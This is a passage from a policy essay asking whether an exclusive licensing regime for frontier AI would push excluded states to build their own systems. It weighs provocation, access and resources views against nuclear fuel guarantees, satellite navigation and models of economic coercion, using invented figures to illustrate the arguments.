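This last argument is strongest against a ban that covers everyone. If two states may each keep 1,000 warheads, one that secretly builds 800 more gains little, but if both have agreed to keep none, a state that secretly builds 800 could dominate the other. An exclusive licensing regime would leave some states with frontier AI, and their systems would limit what an outsider could gain by cheating, much as other countries' arsenals limit what North Korea can do with its own.

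The other part of the case is strategic, and Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, gives it as a conditional argument. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the essay just after an American export-control order had led Anthropic, an American AI company, to shut down its newest models in June 2026. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. The best AI systems give whoever owns them a decisive economic and military advantage.
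2. States that rely on American systems cannot count on keeping access to them.
3. Any reasonable state would therefore conclude that it needs a frontier system of its own, whatever the cost.

Leicht writes that everyone accepts the logic but that critics, himself included, dispute the premises. Models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough. The United States may be a more dependable supplier than it looks, or today's way of building AI may fail and let others catch up by a different route. He thinks the evidence increasingly favours the worst case, though he still calls secure access and mutual dependence the best hope.

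Both premises have to hold, as a small extension of the rule for building makes clear. Let L be the value of licensed access while it lasts, r the chance that it lasts, and F the value of what the state falls back on if it loses access, such as an open-weight model. The best alternative to building is then worth

A = rL + (1 − r)F

In the invented figures below, a frontier system of its own is worth 100 to the state (B), licensed access is worth 90 while it lasts, and building a system costs 50, including expected penalties.

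| Case | r | F | A | B − A | Builds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier decisive, access unreliable | 0.3 | 20 | 41 | 59 | Yes |
| Frontier decisive, access reliable | 0.9 | 20 | 83 | 17 | No |
| Frontier not decisive, access unreliable | 0.3 | 75 | 79.5 | 20.5 | No |

A state doesn't need to build its own frontier AI if it can trust its supplier or could manage with the fallback. The provocation view holds only if many states are in neither position.

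Some European researchers already think they live in that world. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects their reactions. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said that American models can be "shut off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons", and that Europe must develop and run capable models itself. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. In an interview summarised by Reed (2026), Leicht argued that even without a sudden cut-off, countries that lack their own frontier models will by default suffer disruption from AI while getting little of the benefit and having no control over the systems.

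Leicht does not expect every excluded state to start a programme. He thinks no single middle power could pay for one or withstand American pressure, which he expects to extend to trade and defence. The coalition he considers most likely is the European Union, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited to join later. The initial coalition would have 29 states but only one programme, so counting new programmes could greatly understate the strength of the reaction. He also admits that readers may take the plan as a *reductio ad absurdum* showing that the task is too hard.

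### The access view

The main premise is that states want the benefits of AI, and that others can supply those benefits without handing over the ability to build AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* uses the term "benefit-sharing" for arrangements that balance wide access with non-proliferation. If such arrangements work, an excluded state can still get much of what it wants from AI.

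The same shutdown that alarmed Rieck and Kutyniok led Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute to this position. He told the Science Media Center that Europe should secure access through contracts, tie those contracts to investment in data centres, and back them with credible threats over trade. He preferred this to investing more in European AI because he thinks Europe won't be able to develop models that compete with Anthropic's newest. Each measure would make the supplier's side lose more by cutting Europe off, which raises r in the formula above. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy has a compatible definition of sovereignty. He defines it as being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, which does not require a country to make everything itself.

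Leicht took a similar line earlier in 2026, which shows that a prediction depends much more on its premises than on the forecaster's temperament. His *Import Imperatives* warned countries against building their own frontier models at all costs, because frontier development has low margins and the winner takes nearly everything. It recommended several import deals at once, along with domestic systems somewhat below the frontier.

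Having several suppliers can make access much more reliable. If each of two suppliers has a 70% chance of remaining available in a crisis, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one remains available is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. The calculation fails if both companies are under the same government, because one order could stop them both. A second American supplier would therefore protect a European state much better against a commercial dispute than against an export ban.

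The access view also depends on followers being able to tolerate a lag. The think tank ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business tasks and cost a fraction of what American companies charge. A government that could run such a model on its own hardware would have a decent fallback if every contract failed.

A lag also makes a mediocre programme less attractive. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI varies with performance. An excluded state that spent years reaching last year's standard might have been able to download an equivalent model instead.

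On denial, this view relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. Klyman and Piliero, who are otherwise sceptical of the nuclear comparison, accept that neither AI nor nuclear weapons can be built without certain physical inputs. They say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. If the suppliers cooperate, the cost of building rises most for the states furthest behind.

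Supporters of an AI treaty also answer the argument from profit by saying that a state would have to hide an illegal system and so could not make much money from it. A state can keep a bomb secret and still get most of the benefit. Israel has never officially acknowledged its arsenal, yet other governments take it into account. But an AI system produces economic value when companies and ministries use it, and that use is hard to hide.

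Suppose a frontier system of its own would be worth 100 to a state, 80 from commercial use and 20 from military use. Licensed access supplies 65 of the commercial value and none of the military value. If the state could build openly, it would gain 35 over licensed access. If it had to build in secret, it would keep the licence for commercial use and gain only the 20 of military value. If building cost 30, the state would come out ahead by building openly but not by building in secret. These figures are again invented, and the example assumes that the club would punish open use.

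A determined government could get around this reasoning in two ways. A secret system might give it such a military advantage that it no longer needed to fear punishment. Or the system might prove safe and profitable, and other states might decide that punishing its owner was not worth the trouble. But supporters of a treaty can point out that even a government planning to cheat would want everyone else to comply, and that every leading power would prefer weaker ones to stay out. This shared interest in keeping others out resembles the one that helped sustain the NPT.

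### The resources view

Writers more often assume that exclusion changes little than argue for it. On this view, nearly all states either have the money, hardware and motive to build frontier AI and would do so under any rules, or could not build it even if the rules allowed them to. Exclusion would therefore change the outcome only for the very few states in between.

Much of what European experts say about capacity supports this. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told the Science Media Center that Mistral, a French AI company, had "fallen far behind" over two years, and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe needed several providers of its own because commercial companies might stop releasing open-weight models. Building several would be an even larger task. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*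 (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across all of AI technology and should not aim for self-sufficiency.

The cost of keeping up has also risen fast. According to ORF Middle East, the largest cloud companies spent about $256 billion in 2024 and will spend a projected $600–750 billion in 2026. It adds that more countries now take part in AI research, but that this alone has not given them frontier capability. A state that drops out because of these costs would have dropped out without a licensing regime, so neither critics nor supporters of the regime could fairly attribute its exit to the regime.

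Governments also wanted sovereign AI before any of them were shut out. Sovereign AI means models, chips or data centres that a state controls and that no foreign government can switch off. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argued for national strategies of this kind in February, four months before the American order. The Gulf states began investing heavily in 2025, when the Emirati fund MGX helped to finance OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. A defender of the provocation view could answer that some of these governments were already acting out of fear of exclusion, and the dates alone can't settle whether they were.

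For the nuclear half of its argument, the resources view can draw on a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian translation. According to the essay, high costs and pressure from the superpowers often restrained states more than international institutions did. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes because of the expense, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build the bomb anyway. Robichaud's *Asterisk* article, in a passage reprinted as Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, likens the NPT in its early years to a white picket fence. The treaty had no effective verification, and several states with active weapons programmes stayed outside it.

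South Korea and Taiwan, two of the essay's other examples, fit less well. Both abandoned early weapons programmes after the United States offered them protection and access to its markets, and threatened to withdraw military support if they refused. That puts them in the middle group, which is nearly empty on the resources view. To keep them as evidence, supporters of that view would have to show that Washington would have applied the same pressure without any regime. That is possible, since the United States had its own reasons to restrain its allies, but the claim would then be about treaties. A club of AI powers that applied similar pressure could still change what other states do.

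### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some critics object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons at all. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that enthusiasts think too well of the nuclear record. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, so the long absence of nuclear war owes something to luck as well as to good institutions. The essay also argues that governments can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI, and that private companies develop AI faster than states can regulate it. A Romanian summary, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, unlike the material for a bomb.

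These differences don't all favour the same prediction. If people can copy a trained model, a club will find it harder to keep the technology to itself, but an excluded state that obtains a copy will also have less reason to train its own. The net effect of copying depends on how good the available copies are.

The commentary in AI Frontiers also supports both sides. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium met that condition, but chips meet it only for a time because, as Belfield also acknowledged, a ban encourages buyers to make their own or find methods that need fewer. This supports the provocation view. The commentary also suggests that open models slightly behind the frontier may be enough for most businesses and for core military tasks. If so,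 states would have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips, which supports the access view, at least on who would try to reach the frontier.

Private ownership is another difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero cite a count showing that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A nuclear programme started with a government decision, whereas an AI company in an excluded country might pursue the frontier because its investors expect a profit. This would support the resources view if the company would do so even if its country were not excluded, but the provocation view if the company lobbies its government to defy the regime.

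The public release of a technology as powerful and general as AI has no nuclear counterpart, as two experts quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* point out. People in a state that could never train a frontier model may be using one on the day it comes out. Their government then has something to lose, which was Geiping's reason for distrusting the nuclear parallel. He argued that because AI is used throughout the economy, losing it during a diplomatic conflict would harm ordinary business as well as defence.

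Hatz defends the comparison against such criticism. She found that researchers often use the nuclear case for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her defence applies to comparing the effects of exclusion, which would be pointless if AI and nuclear weapons were the same. It gives less support to copying the NPT clause by clause.

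Other critics would avoid the problem with a different kind of agreement. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules on what states do with AI to rules on who may have it. One of their models is the Outer Space Treaty, which lets countries develop powerful space technology but forbids them to station nuclear weapons in space. A similar AI agreement would not put any state in a lower tier, so it would have no exclusion effect. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent, and should come before international frameworks.

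### What each view predicts

The three views predict different behaviour from excluded states, but the number of new AI programmes is a poor test by itself because all three are consistent with some new programmes. A low number could also mean either that few states wanted to build or that many wanted to but could not get the chips. Budgets, negotiating demands and responses to offers of access can help to show which explanation is right.

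The table assumes that a few licensed states continue to develop frontier AI. Each row compares a state with similar states that remain free to build, or with its own plans before the regime.

| What to observe | Provocation view | Access view | Resources view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier projects in excluded states | More, including joint projects by states that had none | Fewer, as states settle for use | About as many as wealth, electricity and earlier plans would suggest |
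| Spending after a supplier cuts off service | Moves towards training frontier models | Moves towards second suppliers, open-weight models and hardware to run them | Soon returns to its earlier trend |
| Demands in negotiations | The right to build, and chips for training | Guaranteed service, with penalties for withdrawal | Much the same investment deals as before |
| Response to a credible offer of lasting access | Most programmes continue, because governments doubt that it will last | Many programmes shrink or stop | Little change |
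| Response to tighter chip controls | Smuggling and local chip-making grow until outsiders approach the frontier | Outsiders fall further behind and stop trying to catch up | Few projects stop, because few excluded states could afford one |
| Result beside the nuclear record | Exclusion leads a larger share of capable states to build | Exclusion provokes very few programmes and prevents more than the NPT did | Exclusion neither provokes nor prevents many |

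## Whether access to AI can replace building it

The provocation view and the access view both assume that AI has large civilian value, but they differ on whether a state can get that value without building AI itself. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how much of AI's value goes to users, how far freely available models lag behind the frontier, and whether a government can trust its supplier.

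### What a ban on building takes away

A state that renounced the bomb lost almost nothing that its economy could have used. Under Project Plowshare, the United States ran 27 nuclear tests to see whether explosions could dig harbours or free natural gas, but no commercial use followed. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 explosions for jobs such as seismic surveys and gas storage before it gave up too. A state that renounced the bomb could still keep nuclear power, because a power station is a separate installation. Most stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%.

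Licensed access to a frontier model can fall short of ownership even when nobody withdraws it. The same parameters do civilian and military work, and the skills that let a model trace an attack also help it carry one out, so a supplier that blocks attackers will sometimes block defenders. After a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, its security team had to sort through more than 17,000 traces of the attackers' actions. According to *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, a closed model's safety guardrails blocked the work, and the team used an open model to reconstruct the break-in within hours.

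A little algebra shows how far civilian value should matter. Let c be the civilian value to a state of having its own frontier system, m the military value, and a the share of c that licensed access supplies. If access supplies none of the military value, the state gains this much by owning a system instead of renting one, before it counts the cost:

B − A = (1 − a)c + m

For the bomb, c was close to zero, and an ally's guarantee covered part of m. For AI, c may be enormous, but only the part that access fails to supply adds to the incentive to build. If c is 100 and access supplies 90% of it, civilian value adds 10. If c grows to 1,000 and access still supplies 90%, it adds 100. Great civilian value therefore doesn't by itself make exclusion from building provocative, but it makes any shortfall in access a stronger reason to build.

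### Who gets the money

Spending on AI development is far easier to see than the gains from using AI. Brookings puts private investment in American AI at about $286 billion in 2025, and the capital spending of five American technology firms at more than $700 billion in 2026. These figures do not measure what AI is worth to a country that uses it.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal in August 2025 how much users gain from generative AI. They asked Americans how much money they would want to give it up for a month, and the average answer was $98. Across some 82 million adult users, this came to about $97 billion for 2024. The main American developers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year, so by this estimate users got more than nine-tenths of the combined total. The estimate rests on a hypothetical question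 and leaves out the gains to businesses, and developers' revenue has grown many times over since. But it is consistent with William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

Most users also live outside the countries that build frontier AI. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that most of the other inputs that make AI productive are outside the United States, so most of the value AI adds should arise abroad too, as long as foreigners can get frontier systems.

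Past innovations may be a poor guide if only two or three companies can supply the best models. Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that how profits are divided depends on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. If models are cheap and interchangeable, the companies that build applications on top of them do well, and Europe's lack of frontier laboratories is no longer a liability. If each generation needs more computing power and stays hard to copy, a few laboratories collect oligopoly profits. Gahntz expects chip and computing providers to win in every case. A licence to train models would not give an excluded state any of those providers' profits, since most states that might want a licence do not make advanced chips.

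Users capture much of the value of today's open models. The Townhall column cites research at Georgia Tech that puts the cost of running an open model at about $0.23 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), against $1.86 for a closed one. These low prices hurt developers. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies, most of which give their best models away, together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even well-funded American firms struggle just behind the frontier, and Leicht notes that Elon Musk's xAI now rents its computing power to Anthropic. An excluded state that paid for a second-best model would be unlikely to recover its money from customers.

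So far, access to AI can deliver most of the economic benefit of building it. A state that only rents AI loses the developers' profits, the taxes on those profits, and any say over what the next model is for. These losses would become large only in an oligopoly like Gahntz's.

### The frontier premium

Cheap models help an excluded state only if they are good enough. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The paper combines this premium with the speed of progress at the frontier to produce four scenarios for countries other than the United States and China.

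In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, with one company or a small group building advanced systems that others can't easily copy. American developers learn to stop distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to ration the best systems, particularly once their military and cyber abilities far exceed those of today's models. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best hope for some countries in this world is to hold a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. The other scenarios, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage, cover the remaining combinations of speed and gap.

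The scenarios are useful because the gap between frontier AI and a shut-out state's fallback determines how valuable that fallback is, which largely determines how provocative the exclusion is. The speed of progress also matters, because a lag of a few months matters little in a slow-moving technology but a great deal in a fast-moving one. The Carnegie paper acknowledges that speed and gap tend to rise together, since progress that depends on vast computing power also favours whoever has the most of it.

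By the best-known measure, the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is fairly small. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored about 152, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored about 159, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag had not clearly shrunk.

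Other measurements mostly give longer lags. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Release dates also understate the gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Most of these estimates fall within a range of four to nine months.

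For ordinary office work, a nine-month-old model is a decent substitute for the newest one, but it is a worse substitute for defending a bank against attackers who have the newest system. The Indian Express opinion article *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down* also argues that a lag in AI will become permanent, because AI helps to build better AI and the leader's advantage compounds. The lag measured so far has not followed this pattern, but it might if leaders automated much of their own research and kept the results to themselves.

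### If the regime also banned open release

All these estimates apply to a world where anyone may publish a model. An exclusive licensing regime might ban publication, since its purpose would be to keep dangerous systems in few hands. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so such a ban would need China to be a member of the regime.

The ban would work slowly because nobody could take back the models that people had already downloaded. On the day it began, the models an excluded state could fall back on would be as good as before. Two years later they would be more than two years behind the frontier, unless somebody outside the club kept improving them. An excluded state would see this coming and might start building its own models long before the old ones became useless.

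A ban would also hurt an excluded state's own programme. Developers behind the frontier learn a lot from those ahead by distilling their models, copying techniques that have already worked, and buying last year's training data at a discount. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The estimate draws on work by the think tank IFP, which reasons that American laboratories should lead by about 13 months because they have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that distillation halves that lead. The evidence on distillation is thin, and most excluded states would start from a far weaker position than China. Still, a ban that made open models less valuable as a fallback would also make a home-built system less valuable, so it would provoke less building than the loss of open models alone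 suggests.

Getting such a ban adopted would be hard. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, an openly partisan blog post by FuneralAI, translated from Chinese, reports that the American government planned to restrict domestic firms' use of open models after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly in 2026. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models, and the government did not ban K3, according to the post. Some of the firms that would lose from a ban are ones whose support a licensing regime would need.

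### When building pays as insurance

A state that rents AI in normal times might still build a system in case it loses access. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut-off would cost the state $40 billion a year, and that its own lagging system would recover half of that, or $20 billion. In years without a cut-off the system adds nothing, because the rented one is better. If p is the chance of a cut-off in any year and K is the yearly cost of the system in billions of dollars, building pays on average when

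20p > K

Building alone would cost the state $30 billion a year and is never worthwhile, because it would save only $20 billion even if a cut-off were certain. If the state instead pays $10 billion to join a shared project, building is worthwhile once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds one half. Open models also change the answer, as the last two rows below show. In one, a free open-weight model would recover $12 billion by itself. In the other, a ban on open release removes that model and also makes the home-built system worse.

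| Case | What the state's own system adds in a cut-off year | Yearly cost to the state | Chance of a cut-off at which building pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builds alone | $20 billion | $30 billion | Never |
| Joins a shared project | $20 billion | $10 billion | Above 50% |
| Joins, but open models would recover $12 billion anyway | $8 billion | $10 billion | Never |
| Joins, with open release banned and a worse system of its own | $12 billion | $10 billion | Above 83% |

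Real costs are likely to be higher. The five American firms in Brookings' figure each spend an average of $140 billion a year, though much of that goes to serving customers rather than training models. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU gather a club of middle powers to share the cost. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* cites Airbus and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as projects no single European country could have paid for.

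The savings from a shared project depend on its members staying. Five equal partners in a project costing $50 billion a year pay $10 billion each. If one leaves, the others pay $12.5 billion each, and the threshold in the second row rises from 50% to 62.5%. If two leave, the threshold rises to 83%. Leicht expects the United States to try to draw individual members away by offering them data centres and exemptions from export controls. He suggests that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance. Such a commitment is easy to design, but it is hard to get parliaments to approve it.

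The example also assumes that owning a system does not affect the chance of a cut-off. Ownership probably lowers it, since a threat is less useful against a state that can cope. Suppose the chance is 40% a year without the system and 20% with it. The expected loss is $16 billion a year without the system and $4 billion with it, since a cut-off would still cost the owner $20 billion. The system therefore saves $12 billion a year and is worth a $10 billion share, even though the chance of a cut-off is below one half in both cases.

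### Building to avoid being coerced

That last effect is the main subject of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, one dominant country, which they call the hegemon, supplies something that others need, and events run in this order:

1. Every government chooses its policies, such as subsidies for domestic substitutes or limits on the hegemon's product.
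2. The hegemon threatens to withhold its product from foreign firms unless they do something it wants, such as pay it, restrict trade with a rival or make a political concession.
3. Each foreign firm gives in, or refuses and goes without.

The most a hegemon can demand from a country is the difference between what the country has if it gives in and what it has if it refuses. If a country gets 100 from the hegemon's system and would have 40 without it, the hegemon can extract up to 60. If the country spends 20 on a substitute that would leave it with 70 after losing access, the hegemon can extract only 30. Spending 20 has saved the country 30, even if nobody ever uses the substitute. This gives excluded states a reason to pay for mediocre AI that would make no commercial sense.

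But every country reasons this way. Clayton and colleagues start with the American-led payments system, which becomes more useful as more people join it. A country that switches to its own substitute makes the shared system worse for everyone else, but does not take that loss into account. In the simplest version of their model, every country cuts itself off completely and ends up worse off than if there had been neither coercion nor defences against it. The hegemon loses too, because it has nobody left to coerce. It can therefore gain by committing in advance to coerce less, for instance through an international organisation.

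A state may not need much of a substitute, however. Power in the model rises steeply as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. In the type of production function that Clayton and colleagues use, losing suppliers that account for a share s of spending on an input multiplies the input's effective cost by

(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

where e measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. Take e = 5 for illustration. If the hegemon has 95% of the market, losing it raises the effective cost by about 111%. At 85% the rise is about 61%. Going from 75% to 65%, also a cut of ten points, only brings the rise down from 41% to 30%. The first bit of diversification buys the most safety. For AI, that argues for a second supplier or a stock of open models well before it argues for a frontier programme.

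Data on trade disputes give the fear some support. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) covers 45 decisions to use economic pressure and finds that the state applying it had the advantage in 35. The most lopsided relationships, above 0.8 on the paper's scale, made up 31% of all pairs of countries but 71% of the cases of coercion. States that depend heavily on a supplier are right to worry, although neither the United States nor China mainly targeted the partners over which it had the greatest advantage.

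The model partly fits a licensing club, which should face fewer rival programmes if it can credibly give up using AI access as leverage. The model fits less well when the supplier acts for reasons unrelated to the buyer. Leicht describes the harm to allies from the June 2026 order against Anthropic as collateral damage from a domestic security decision. A promise not to coerce would not have applied to that decision. A useful guarantee would also have to limit what the supplier's government may do in an emergency, and few governments accept such limits.

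### Guaranteed nuclear fuel

The long history of nuclear fuel supply gives evidence on whether states accept such guarantees. The machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so suppliers have tried to persuade other states to buy fuel instead of enriching uranium themselves.

Access to foreign nuclear fuel has mostly worked as a substitute for enriching it at home. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and most of them buy enriched fuel from abroad. The United Arab Emirates went furthest, giving up enrichment altogether in a 2009 agreement with the United States. It also obtained a promise that it could reopen those terms if a neighbour got a better deal, and it later signed fuel contracts with six foreign companies, including Russian and European ones. States could rely on foreign fuel mainly because they could buy it in an ordinary competitive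 market with sellers under several governments. Frontier AI has no such market yet. Enrichment is also expensive for a country with only a few reactors, so some of these states would have bought their fuel abroad anyway.

Nuclear suppliers have broken commitments to their buyers. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to India's Tarapur power station for thirty years, but after India's 1974 nuclear test Congress passed a law that stopped the shipments. France took over the supply in 1982. Iran bought a share in a French-led enrichment company in the 1970s but got no uranium from it after the revolution. Pakistan spent decades under American nuclear sanctions. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, compares American offers of AI access with the nuclear assistance of the 1950s. It describes such knowledge as leased and says the owner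 can end the lease.

The IAEA set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan to cover this risk. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes how it works in *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان.. هل يصبح المحطة الختامية لليورانيوم الإيراني؟*. The bank has room for 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett and nearly as much from the United States. The agency owns the uranium, and a member state can apply for it if sanctions, a supply crisis or political trouble prevent it from buying fuel, provided it uses the uranium only in power reactors.

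When the agency's board approved the bank in December 2010, no member voted against it, but six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. Many developing countries feared that guaranteed fuel would be used to argue against letting them enrich their own uranium. An offer of access can look like exclusion if the provider expects something in return. The first uranium did not arrive until October 2019.

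The obvious failure is Iran, which went on enriching uranium after Russia agreed to supply fuel for its only nuclear power station, at Bushehr. Al Bayan reports an IAEA estimate that Iran had accumulated about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far beyond what a power reactor needs. The fuel bank opened much too late to have prevented this. But fuel guarantees remove only the civilian reason for enriching. A government that wants the option of a bomb, or that refuses to let its enemies decide what it may do, still has reason to build its own enrichment plants.

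World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026) reports that the president of Kazakhstan, which hosts the bank, announced plans for a national reserve that would supply the country's future power stations for more than a century. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the head of the country's atomic agency said the reserve would be for Kazakhstan's exclusive use, and that he wants to make fuel for the new stations at home. Kazakhstan can build the reserve cheaply because it is the world's largest uranium producer, and the plan does not amount to enriching its own uranium. Still, the plan suggests that a state can trust an international guarantee and also want its own stockpile.

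AI access is harder to store than uranium, which can still fuel a reactor after twenty years in a warehouse. A downloaded model falls further behind the newest ones every month. An AI version of the fuel bank would therefore need regular deposits of new models and enough chips to run them, kept somewhere no single supplier could switch them off. The club would have to hand over the systems it wanted to restrict, or at least let a neutral body operate them.

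### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the best example of free access failing to stop large powers from building their own systems. The American military runs it, and anyone can use its civilian signal without paying. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made that signal less accurate, and it kept a better, encrypted one for its own forces and allies. The European Union decided in 2002 to build Galileo, which began offering services in 2016. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020.

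Neither Europe nor China was excluded from building, so their programmes are not direct evidence of the exclusion effect. They show how much a large power values autonomy when it already has most of the civilian benefit. European officials did not want transport and emergency services to depend on a foreign military system, and they also hoped for jobs and contracts. Chinese commanders could not plan a war with the United States around a signal that the United States controlled. In the earlier formula, free GPS supplied nearly all of c and, for China, none of m.

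Both projects also cost little compared with AI. The EU budgeted about €10 billion for Galileo and a smaller companion system between 2007 and 2020, or less than €1 billion a year. Latecomers could also catch up, because what a navigation satellite has to do changes little over time. Galileo's civilian signal is now at least as accurate as that of GPS. In AI, a state that spends a hundred times as much may still be behind when it finishes. So although the navigation programmes are strong evidence that large powers want control, they are weak evidence that those powers would pay what it costs in AI.

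The one real case of exclusion came when Britain left the EU and lost its place in developing Galileo's encrypted service for governments, to which it had contributed money and technology. The British government was angry, and within months, in 2018, it set aside £92 million to study a rival system. Estimates of the full cost ran from £3 billion to £5 billion. In 2020 it dropped the plan and turned to cheaper options, because the system would have been expensive and Britain already had a good alternative. It could still use the civilian signals of both Galileo and GPS and, as an American ally, the military signal of GPS.

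## Whether the inputs to AI can be withheld

Britain dropped its navigation system because building one would have cost too much for what it added. An exclusive licensing regime would try to put excluded states in the same position by raising C, the cost of building. Critics doubt that it could, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while AI needs chips, electricity, data and published ideas, which exist all over the world and mostly serve harmless purposes. If they are right, the regime could provoke excluded states into building their own AI without being able to stop them.

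The nuclear controls were less effective than this contrast suggests, because the inputs to a bomb became much easier to get over time. The inputs to AI also can't be treated alike, because some have a single supplier and others have no supplier that anyone could control.

### What a bomb requires

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Nobody sells bomb-grade material openly, so a state must make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium. In the 1940s enrichment meant gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. According to a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), the American plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used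 nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

The gas centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it at high speed, ended the need for anything so large. The same passage describes a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it in a space the size of a school cafeteria and power it with one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

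R. Scott Kemp, the MIT nuclear engineer who wrote that passage, thinks the main obstacle left is organisational. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at this.

### What nuclear supply controls achieved

Nuclear suppliers began to coordinate after India's nuclear explosion in 1974 showed that a state could turn civilian nuclear help to other uses. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, seven of them first met as what became that group in London in 1975. The guidelines they published in 1978 called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. But the group then stopped meeting until 1991, and it had no common rules for dual-use goods, which are industrial products that can also help to make weapons.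 Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying such goods for its nuclear programme, but took several years to arrange controls with other suppliers because there was no forum in which to raise the matter.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control dual-use goods in 1992, after discovering how close Iraq had come to a bomb with the help of such imports, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. The first list had 67 categories, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. In 2004 the members added a rule that lets them block any export they suspect is meant for a weapons programme, even if it is not on a list. The group now has 48 participating governments, but it is voluntary, and in 2008 it exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

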